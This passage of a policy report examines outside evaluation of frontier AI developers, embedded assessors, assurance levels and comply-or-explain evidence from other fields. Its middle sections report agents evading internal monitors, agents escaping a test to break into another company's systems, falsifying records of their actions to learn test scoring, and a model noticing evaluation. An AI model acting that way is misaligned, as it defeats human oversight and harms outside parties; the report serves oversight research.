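Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1, though this reading is not official. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Evaluators therefore need the deepest access to the models that a company would least want to lose. They consider AL2 clearly feasible because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. As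 of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

A company worried about one kind of disclosure can sometimes offer another. One that does not want to reveal much about its training data could let evaluators retrain the model and see what abilities emerge. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. Evaluators also need time to use deeper access. The British institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so white-box access would probably have added little.

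### How sure an outsider can be

Even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to trust what the company provides. For example, it could inspect every signal inside a model without knowing that the company planned to release a different version. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At the first level, which the paper recommends as a baseline for all frontier AI, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the risks of the company as a whole. Nobody yet has the methods for the third and fourth levels, where auditors assume progressively less and, at the fourth, can rule out that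 the company has deceived them about anything important.

Reporting a level of assurance may be a better response to secrecy than granting an exemption. If a company withholds its training records, the auditors can continue without them and report a lower level. Customers and regulators would then know that secrecy had limited the audit. This works only if the auditors describe what they could not see and someone treats a low level as a reason for caution.

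Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to reach a higher level without wide disclosure. A company could show its most sensitive documents to only a few of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material the company cannot share directly, although the auditors would have to trust the summary.

### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

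In embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company instead of connecting remotely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can be safer as well as more informative than remote access. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company building does not need to send login details over the internet or keep files on a less secure network. European Central Bank inspectors similarly get a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to the relevant systems.

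Embedded evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. They would test live systems, interview staff, attend meetings and read records such as incident reports. The paper recommends that they examine at least three subjects:

- whether the company's monitoring would catch harmful behaviour by the AI agents it uses internally, and whether somebody would review the alarm in time
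- whether those agents can escape their restrictions or obtain computing power and passwords they don't need
- whether models develop harmful tendencies during training, and whether the methods for preventing this will work on more capable models

The last subject requires access to versions saved during training, because the finished model may no longer show a warning sign. During one stage of training, for instance, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who saw only the final version could not have tracked that change.

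To protect secrets, the company could log evaluators' activity, keep them away from unrelated projects and check any notes they want to take out of the building. It could also bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. With strict enough limits, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee who is free to join a rival. The paper also proposes that the company give evaluators any relevant information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. This is a form of "comply or explain", but it applies to each document or system and doesn't let the company refuse the whole assessment.

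Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its plans for carrying out the evaluators' recommendations, or its reasons for rejecting them.

Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety and, if that person did not resolve them, to the board or another oversight body. The paper recommends that the most serious unresolved cases eventually go to a government body, but predicts that this will be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. A company may refuse to host evaluators if it thinks they will report it to the authorities.

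### What outsiders have found

In March 2026 METR tried this kind of assessment at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored, and that the system entirely missed work that agents passed to other agents. Anthropic fixed the second problem within a day. METR thought the first would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator working remotely would probably have missed it.

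METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies loss of control, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and the laptops they used never left the building. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

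The two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. That average hid a dangerous gap, because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the incident began.

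The investigators planned to spend two days on site but worked there for six. They reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents used. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In about 7% of the records they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record differ from what they had done. A company relying on those records would have had an incomplete and partly false account of the incident. The investigators concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test scored them.

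Government testers have found problems in released products too. In July 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. The testers had seen the product before release but attacked the released version, so this shows the value of outside expertise more clearly than that of testing before release.

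The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse that year, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, though the number doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were. Both governments' testers had received unusually sensitive material from OpenAI and Anthropic, including details of how the companies' safeguards worked and lists of known weaknesses. The companies therefore shared some of the information that could most help an attacker.

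Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found concerning behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse, but found that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models. The models were already public and neither company had to reveal how it trained them, so the exercise provides little evidence about deeper access. But it shows that a developer can let even a direct competitor run useful tests.

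These cases show that outsiders find real problems, but not how often they do, because companies and evaluators are more likely to announce a discovery than an uneventful test.

### When outside testing added little

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models were partly out of date when the results appeared, because both companies had since released newer models that they said were improved. In another evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An evaluator can learn from such an assurance whether the company disagrees, but nobody can use it to check the internal results.

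The Hugging Face investigators found more than they could properly read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators also could not query the model or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. Their findings are valuable, but weaker evidence than the size of the investigation suggests.

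Longer visits and deeper access would help with these problems, but even an evaluator with every document and unlimited time might not know how a model will behave when millions of people use it. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results about a model's behavior outside the settings in which evaluators tested it. This is a reason not to treat either an independent evaluation or the developer's own tests as proof of safety.

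Secrecy can also prevent the public from benefiting from an evaluation. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer exercise, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI later told Reuters that it normally lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. That would improve on the terms of the exercise, since readers need to know when something important is missing.

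### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, publicly challenged the company's reasons. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, whom he credits with revealing the scale of the incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

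Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three fired employees urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and said the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

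OpenAI gave a different account in a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered, and denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason for the dismissals.

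Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it could not fairly disclose, or it may have used a confidentiality rule to punish people who were too open with evaluators. Either way, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. A company can reassure its staff by stating in writing what they may tell evaluators, whom to ask when they are unsure, and that they will not be fired for answering honestly within those limits.

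### How OpenAI's new agreements limit access

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources the assessors could receive, depending on their task. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice.

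OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments yet, that it expected to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors could ask to speak to other staff. The terms give assessors less access than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September, but much more than a short test of the finished model would.

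One of Apollo's terms deals with secrecy quite well. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, OpenAI could keep the detail out of the report, but readers could still learn that Apollo had an unanswered question.

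### Which objections could support an exemption

Trade secrets are a reason to control where evaluators work, what they take away and whom they work for next, but they don't justify an exemption, because the company already trusts employees with the same secrets. The risk of weight theft is a good reason to keep the weights on the company's own servers, where evaluators can still test the model. If a finding is dangerous, the company and the evaluator can give the details to the AI Office and withhold them from the public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate the visit, which would reduce the burden on other staff, and a company that still finds the burden too great can delay its launch.

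A security emergency could justify postponing an evaluation. If a developer discovers attackers inside its network, opening new accounts for outsiders that week would be reckless. But the model's release should wait too. Otherwise the developer could use the emergency to launch a model that nobody outside has evaluated, and it would have less reason to end the emergency quickly.

The case for an exemption is strongest when the law prohibits outside evaluation. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help design nuclear weapons, and the law forbids it to share the questions or results with anyone who lacks a security clearance. If no cleared evaluator is available, even in government, the developer can't lawfully arrange that evaluation. The exemption should cover only the tests that the law restricts, and the developer should have to name the law. The developer would still need outside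 evaluators to test for risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

A company might instead claim that every available evaluator has poor security. That claim falls under the Code's failed-search exemption, and the AI Office could ask whether the company had offered to let the evaluators work on its premises and computers, under the same rules as its staff. If it had not, the evaluators' poor network security would be a weak justification, because they could have done the work without using their own networks.

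## Does having to give reasons change conduct? Evidence from other fields

Under the EU Code, a developer that says it could not find a suitable evaluator because the evaluators' security was too weak must put that reason in writing. The drafters evidently expected this duty to make developers more careful about going without an evaluation. It is too early to tell from the AI Office's experience whether it does, but British listed companies have had a similar duty since the 1990s. Most of these companies follow the rules even though they could depart from them by giving an explanation. When companies depart from a rule, their explanations are often poor and few people seem to read them, so something other than fear of having an explanation rejected may be leading most companies to comply.

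### Why a reason might restrain a company

A written reason gives officials facts to check, and it can later be evidence against the company. Suppose a company writes in March that no biosecurity evaluator could start before June. If it gives the same reason in September, an official can ask why it didn't book an evaluator for the autumn once it knew about the shortage. If a journalist finds three evaluators the company never contacted, the company will look careless or dishonest.

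A duty to give reasons can also change conduct before anyone reads them. The European Commission noted in an April 2014 impact assessment that explanations require a company to reflect on its own arrangements. An employee drafting the justification may find there isn't a good one and persuade her managers to hire an evaluator.

Giving reasons has none of these effects if the reasons are too vague to check. "Outside evaluation was not appropriate for this release" could describe any model. Once a company's lawyers find a sentence that nobody objects to, they can reuse it for the next model. Even a specific reason has little effect unless it is read by someone who can act on it.

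A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. A company that thinks only about cost will have the evaluation if

C < p × L + R

C is the cost of the evaluation, including any delay to the launch, and p is the probability that somebody examines the company's reason and rejects it. L is what a rejection would cost the company, and R is the damage to its reputation from going without an evaluation, even if nobody rejects the reason.

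The figures in this example are invented. The evaluators charge $2 million and the company expects to lose $20 million by launching four weeks late, so C is $22 million. There is a one in five chance that an official examines the justification closely and a one in two chance that the official then rejects it, so p is 10%. A rejection would cost $100 million in fines, extra tests and restricted sales. The damage to the company's reputation is $5 million. The right-hand side is therefore $10 million plus $5 million, or $15 million, which is less than C, so the company skips the evaluation.

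If the official examined every justification, p would rise to 50% and the right-hand side to $55 million. The company would then choose to be evaluated, even though the penalty hadn't changed. It would also choose to be evaluated if it could avoid the delay by booking evaluators early, because C would fall to $2 million. An authority can therefore change the company's decision by reading justifications more carefully, making evaluations easier to arrange, or raising fines.

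But C also depends on what the company expects the evaluators to find. If its staff suspect the model is dangerous, an evaluation might delay the launch by six months instead of four weeks. A duty just strong enough to get the average developer to test its model will therefore be too weak for the developer whose model most needs testing, unless the authority checks the riskiest models more closely or imposes heavier penalties for bad reasons not to test them.

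### What British companies did after the Cadbury Report

Sir Adrian Cadbury's committee reported on the running of British companies in 1992. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) describe "comply or explain" as the committee's practical way to establish a code without requiring every company to be run the same way. Later committees asked for better reasons. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, traces the change from "reasons" in 1992 to a duty to "explain and justify" in 1995, and then to explanations reflecting a company's "special circumstances" in 1998.

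The most detailed study of what companies did next is *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), by three economists at the London School of Economics. They followed 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. They read 1,286 company-years of annual reports and checked each against eight provisions of the code then in force, making 10,288 checks in total.

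Companies complied in 84.7% of these cases, and the rate rose from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004. Over the same period, the share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from more than 90% to 44%.

There was no comparison group without a code, so some of the rise may have had other causes, such as the scandals at Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002. But the pattern across provisions suggests the code itself had an effect. The largest increases were for two provisions that were either absent from Cadbury's original code or less strict in it. The share of companies limiting directors' contracts to a year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Compliance with the audit committee provision, most of which was already in Cadbury's code, barely changed.

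The explanations were much weaker. The economists counted a reason as good if it gave specific, verifiable facts about the company, even if those facts didn't make a convincing business case. In 1998 the engineering group BBA met this test when it said that three non-executive directors had joined in the past year and the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior one. Rentokil Initial failed the test when it said that its longer contracts were in the company's best interests.

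Of every ten departures, roughly two had no explanation, although the rules required one. Six had an unconvincing explanation and only two had a good one. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, likewise reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

Individual companies did not learn to explain themselves better either. Most repeated the same reason every year until they suddenly complied in full. If shareholders had been rejecting weak reasons, companies would probably have tried stronger ones before complying. Arcot and colleagues conclude that any pressure from shareholders was for compliance, and that shareholders hardly cared about the quality of the explanation.

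The supermarket chain Morrisons shows how few consequences a bad explanation could have. It departed from six of the eight provisions, gave poor reasons or none, and had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently tolerated this while the company did well. In July 2004, after buying a competitor, Morrisons issued its first profit warning in 106 years, and three more soon followed. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and added four more by September. Its reasons had been weak for years, but shareholders acted only after they had lost money. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied companies with a long record of departures, which they call "serial non-compliers", and considered how far a good share price served to justify non-compliance.

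Shareholders' inattention may have lowered their returns. Arcot and colleagues report that companies that complied or gave specific reasons earned investors over 12% a year more than companies that gave general reasons or none. The comparison adjusts for company size and for how highly the market valued each company's assets, but not for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The higher returns probably came from good management, which also helps a company explain itself, rather than from the explanations. If so, a vague reason would be a useful warning sign for anyone who reads it.

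### The same duty across Europe

In 2009 the consultancy RiskMetrics studied comply or explain for the European Commission. It sampled 270 listed companies in 18 countries, according to a summary by Guberna, the Belgian directors' institute, titled *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*. Sturm (2016), in *Corporate Governance in the EU and U.S.*, reports that 77% of the companies disclosed at least one departure from their governance code, and that RiskMetrics sorted their explanations into five kinds. The last column below shows how an AI developer might write each kind, using invented examples.

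| Kind of explanation | Share | What a developer that skipped outside evaluation might write |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the company | 34% | "Two teams answered our March call, and neither could start before June." |
| Transitional | 5% | "We have hired an evaluator, who starts in October." |
| Limited: other information but no reason | 26% | "Our own staff ran additional biology tests." |
| General disagreement with the rule | 19% | "We do not believe that outside tests add value." |
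| None | 16% | "No outside evaluator took part." |

The bottom three rows add up to 61%, which is why the Commission wrote in 2014 that companies had failed to adequately explain over 60% of departures. Only a quarter of the investors surveyed found the explanations satisfactory. The Commission added that matters had not improved much since 2009.

The British companies in the sample explained every departure, whereas Arcot and colleagues had found that 17% of British departures between 1998 and 2004 had no explanation. The practice may have improved, but an even split of the sample would have included only 15 companies from each country, too few to be sure. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the British code, again found unexplained departures in a later review, along with stock phrases that would not convince a reader.

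Explanations were least informative on directors' pay and most informative on auditing. This may be because directors would rather not discuss their own pay. If so, AI developers could give their vaguest reasons when an evaluation threatens a valuable launch. The required format also mattered. Hungarian companies had to respond to the code provision by provision, and they gave by far the most explanations but the least informative ones, many of them repetitive or incomplete. A template with a box for every risk could have the same effect on Model Reports.

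The Commission also asked companies, investors and others how to fix the problem. A large majority agreed that companies should give detailed explanations, but most opposed letting a monitoring body check whether the explanations were informative and demand more where they were not. Many of these opponents thought that shareholders, boards and auditors already checked the explanations. The evidence on shareholder voting does not support this view. The Commission found that minority shareholders cast only 37% of their votes at European company meetings and that only 2–3% of votes went against a typical resolution.

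Sturm writes that at the time of the RiskMetrics study, Britain's financial regulator checked only that a company had published a statement, and did not judge whether the statement was accurate or adequate.

### Fewer departures, and one good excuse that never runs out

British companies now depart from the code much less often. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that 94% of them complied with every provision, or all but one or two, in 2014. Sir Win Bischoff, who chaired the FRC at the time, argued that the freedom to explain had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. This is one of the better arguments for the approach, since a legislature that can't allow exceptions has to write a rule that every company can meet.

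The decline continued. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that 25 of 100 randomly chosen companies disclosed at least one departure, down from 28 in 2024, 63 in 2023 and 73 in 2022. Pensions account for part of the decline. Many companies used to explain why directors had better pension terms than other staff, but only three did in 2025.

Some of the apparent compliance may not be real. The law firm HSF Kramer's note *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) reports that an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their annual reports. If investors dislike every departure, a company may find it easier to claim compliance than to defend a sensible exception. A regulator that reads only the explanations will miss these companies, because they have not given any.

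One provision of the British code, a close parallel to outside evaluation, recommends that a company have outsiders review its board's performance at least every three years. In the 2025 sample, eight companies explained why they had not followed this recommendation, and a minority gave very little detail. The FRC paraphrases the explanation of one company that had used an internal questionnaire and thought its anonymity was enough to produce honest answers. The FRC suggests that a company could explain itself better by saying when outsiders last reviewed the board, why they didn't this year and whether it plans to invite them back.

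The FRC then gives an example of a stronger explanation. An outside review was due in 2021, but many directors had changed, and each year the board decided that an outside review would be of limited benefit. It ran internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and would decide in 2025 what to do next.

This explanation is specific, candid and easy to check. But the company had put off its outside review for at least three years and still had not promised to have one. An AI developer could explain equally well why it skipped the evaluation of each of its next four models. Clear reasons make an omission easier to judge, but they do not limit how often a company may repeat it.

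### Is the British approach worn out?

Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, argue that Britain should abolish both its corporate governance code and comply or explain. They consider much of the code irrelevant and object that expectations of disclosure and compliance have escalated. In the Institute of Directors' article *From principles to prosperity*, a former investment manager who once strongly supported comply or explain at Standard Life Investments makes a related complaint. He says today's large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't discuss governance properly with each one. He adds that a company risks an angry reaction if it departs from any of the code's 41 provisions, so few companies think departing is worth the trouble.

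The FRC is trying to restore the standing of explanations as an alternative to complying with its code. In November 2024, it urged investors and their advisers to support companies' use of the code's flexibility, while noting that explanations could still be better (FRC, 2024). In March 2026, it issued guidance telling investors that a well-reasoned departure from the code is not a failure of governance (FRC, 2026). HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* mentions past concerns that some investors prefer full compliance to an approach tailored to the company.

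Under the British code, this preference for complying over explaining is a defect, because a company with a good reason to be different may conform anyway. It would matter less in AI evaluation. If developers had outsiders test their models because an explanation would look bad, the public would still benefit from the tests, and the main drawback would be some unnecessary work for scarce evaluators.

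British compliance is therefore encouraging, but it came about under easier conditions. Appointing another director or shortening a contract costs a large company very little, so even a small R is enough in the inequality. Outside evaluation can delay an AI launch worth far more than those changes cost. R also depends on what other companies do. A company stands out if it departs from a provision that nine in ten follow, but if two of four leading AI developers skipped outside evaluation, neither would look unusual.

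### When a company can excuse itself in silence

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows what can happen when nobody has to give a reason. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered if, for example, the employer relies on its score alone or gives the score more weight than any other criterion.

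The employer decides whether its tool meets that description. If it concludes that a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the score, it doesn't have to get an audit or explain to anyone how it reached that conclusion.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Some of the 373 employers without a posted audit may have ignored the law, but others may not have used such tools, or may have used them in ways the law doesn't cover. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which is what the title refers to.

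The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When a company's website shows no audit, an inspector has to investigate how the company hires before concluding that anything is wrong. But the city had relied mostly on complaints, and candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it on them.

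A duty to explain would have helped even if the explanations had been bad. If each of the 373 employers had been required to state whether it used a screening tool and why the law did not cover it, the city could have checked a sample and used any false statement as evidence. Frontier AI developers are easier to identify, since the companies that release the leading models are well known. But an outsider may not know how much computing power a developer used or which models it uses internally, so a developer that silently decides it is below a threshold would be in much the same position as these employers.

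### Reasons for rejecting an auditor's advice

The EU's Digital Services Act requires reasons at a different point, after the audit. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit, and no reason excuses them from it. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend how to comply and by when. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report. It must justify not following any recommendation and set out any alternative measures it has taken.

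Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform assesses risks to children only once a year and recommends doing so before each major change to its service. If the platform doesn't follow the recommendation, it has to explain why the recommendation is wrong or what it did instead. A general claim that audits have limited value isn't enough. The auditor can check the platform's answer the next year. The platform must also publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, although it may remove confidential information.

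This makes a vague answer easier to recognise than under the British code, because the reader can compare it with a finding that someone else wrote. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that failed badly among the factories in Gujarat. The platform also has less to explain if the auditor makes few recommendations.

The European Commission, which reads the platforms' implementation reports, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. However, the Commission had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the platforms published their first audits. The fine shows that platforms have to take the Commission seriously, but it is not evidence that a poor explanation in an implementation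 report leads to a penalty.

Under an equivalent duty for AI, the developer would not decide whether to be evaluated, and would have to give reasons only when it rejected the evaluators' recommendations. That would avoid disputes about whether a developer had searched seriously for an evaluator. A developer that could not find one would still need an exemption.

### How the AI Act lets providers classify their own systems

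Separately from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act lets some providers exempt themselves. It treats AI systems in certain sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education and policing, as high-risk, which brings extensive duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

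The provider can't use just any argument. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

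A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but one that scores candidates on their likely performance could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before putting the system on the market and to give the document to national authorities on request. As adopted in 2024, the act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, state which condition it relies on and summarise its grounds. If an authority finds that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to comply and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules.

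The European Parliament's stricter 2023 version would have required providers to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object. This would have ensured that an official read each provider's reasons before letting them stand, but it would also have required enough officials to read them all. Under the final text, an authority usually sees the reasons only if it notices a system and asks for them.

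In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration, so that the provider would only have to keep the assessment on file. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in January 2026 because it would weaken accountability. They had a good point, since an official can't request the file on a system she doesn't know about, and job candidates couldn't find out that an employer's supplier had claimed an exemption. Without the register, Article 6 would be more like New York's law, except that there would still be an assessment on file that could be requested.

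In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of authorities rejecting such assessments.

### Which features seem to matter

The four regimes differ in who can reject a reason and in what a company must disclose.

| Regime | Who can act on a bad reason | Must the reason meet set conditions? | Is it public? | When must the company justify itself again? |
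|---|---|---|---|---|
| British governance code | Shareholders | No | Yes | Every year |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | City agency, but it receives no reason | The law defines covered tools | No | Never |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission | No, but it must answer a specific recommendation | Yes, with redactions | After each yearly audit that is not fully positive |
| AI Act, Article 6 | National authorities | Yes, one of four | Summary in a register, under the 2024 text | No fixed date |

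Publishing reasons seems to achieve little on its own. British companies have done so for three decades, and most of the reasons examined in the studies were uninformative. The published record did give shareholders something to use against Morrisons once its profits fell. Such a record is a reasonable safeguard when the harm is a lower share price, because new directors can repair some of the damage, but a poor one when the harm could be an epidemic.

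Having a reader who can reject the reason probably matters more, but none of these cases proves it, because the two European regimes with a strong regulator are too new. AI has an advantage here because the AI Office follows far fewer companies than an index fund and can read every justification. That is the change that raised p from 10% to 50% in the inequality. But an official who accepts a weak excuse loses nothing unless something goes wrong, whereas inattentive shareholders lose their own money.

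Having only a handful of developers also makes it harder to judge a reason by comparison. RiskMetrics could sort hundreds of explanations and see which were typical. An official reviewing AI developers may have only one other company's search to compare with, and the two companies could settle on the same convenient wording.

Fixed conditions for exemption would rule out the explanation British companies favoured, "in the best interests of the company", without argument. Legislators don't have to guess all of these conditions in advance. For each provision, Arcot and colleagues compared how often companies that departed from it gave a specific reason with how often they gave none. Companies that departed from the provision requiring at least one third of a board to be non-executive directors more often gave no reason than a specific one. Arcot and colleagues suggested that Britain could make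 this provision compulsory with little harm, since 98% of companies already complied and hardly any of the rest seemed to have a good reason not to. The AI Office could do the same with the Code's two exemptions. If after three years no developer had documented a real shortage of evaluators for cyberattacks, the Office could recommend ending the failed-search exemption for that risk.

A yearly deadline does little if a company can resubmit the same text, as most of the companies that Arcot and colleagues followed did. The FRC's model explanation also covers several years of postponement. If the excuse truly expired, a developer could, for example, rely on a failed search for one model but not for the next one it released in the same risk area. It would then have to book an evaluator between the two launches, and a developer that knew this in advance would have little reason to let the first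 search fail.

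## What AI developers have done when they could skip outside evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the fullest public records, have usually brought in outside evaluators even when no law required it, but have often given the evaluators only a few days. Several competitors have disclosed little about whether they used any. Only the companies and the AI Office can see the justifications that the EU Code requires, so the public evidence comes mainly from system cards, surveys and the excuses that developers gave journalists.

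### Eight developers in 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers had each used outside evaluators for a recent model. Only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released by signatories after the Code took effect in August 2025, so the comparison mostly shows what companies did voluntarily.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | What they examined | Longest period before release |
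|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and the American and British government testers | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, deception, autonomy, safeguards | Two to three weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and the British institute | Harmful tendencies such as deception | Less than a week |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, harm to society | Three to five weeks |
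| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Not stated | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy | General safety, scheming, cyberattacks | Not stated |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | | |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | | |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | | |

According to its own survey answers, xAI gave outside evaluators the most time and let them use a version without safety training. It did not name the evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether the answers are right or what they found. Google did not name its evaluators either. It paid them for their time, and its own staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports.

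OpenAI named all nine organisations but had the final say on which excerpts from their reports went into its system card. The outside tests finished after OpenAI had made GPT-5 widely available to its own staff. This timing matters because a developer could lose control of a model inside the company before any customer uses it. xAI and Z.ai reported finishing their outside tests before making their models widely available to staff.

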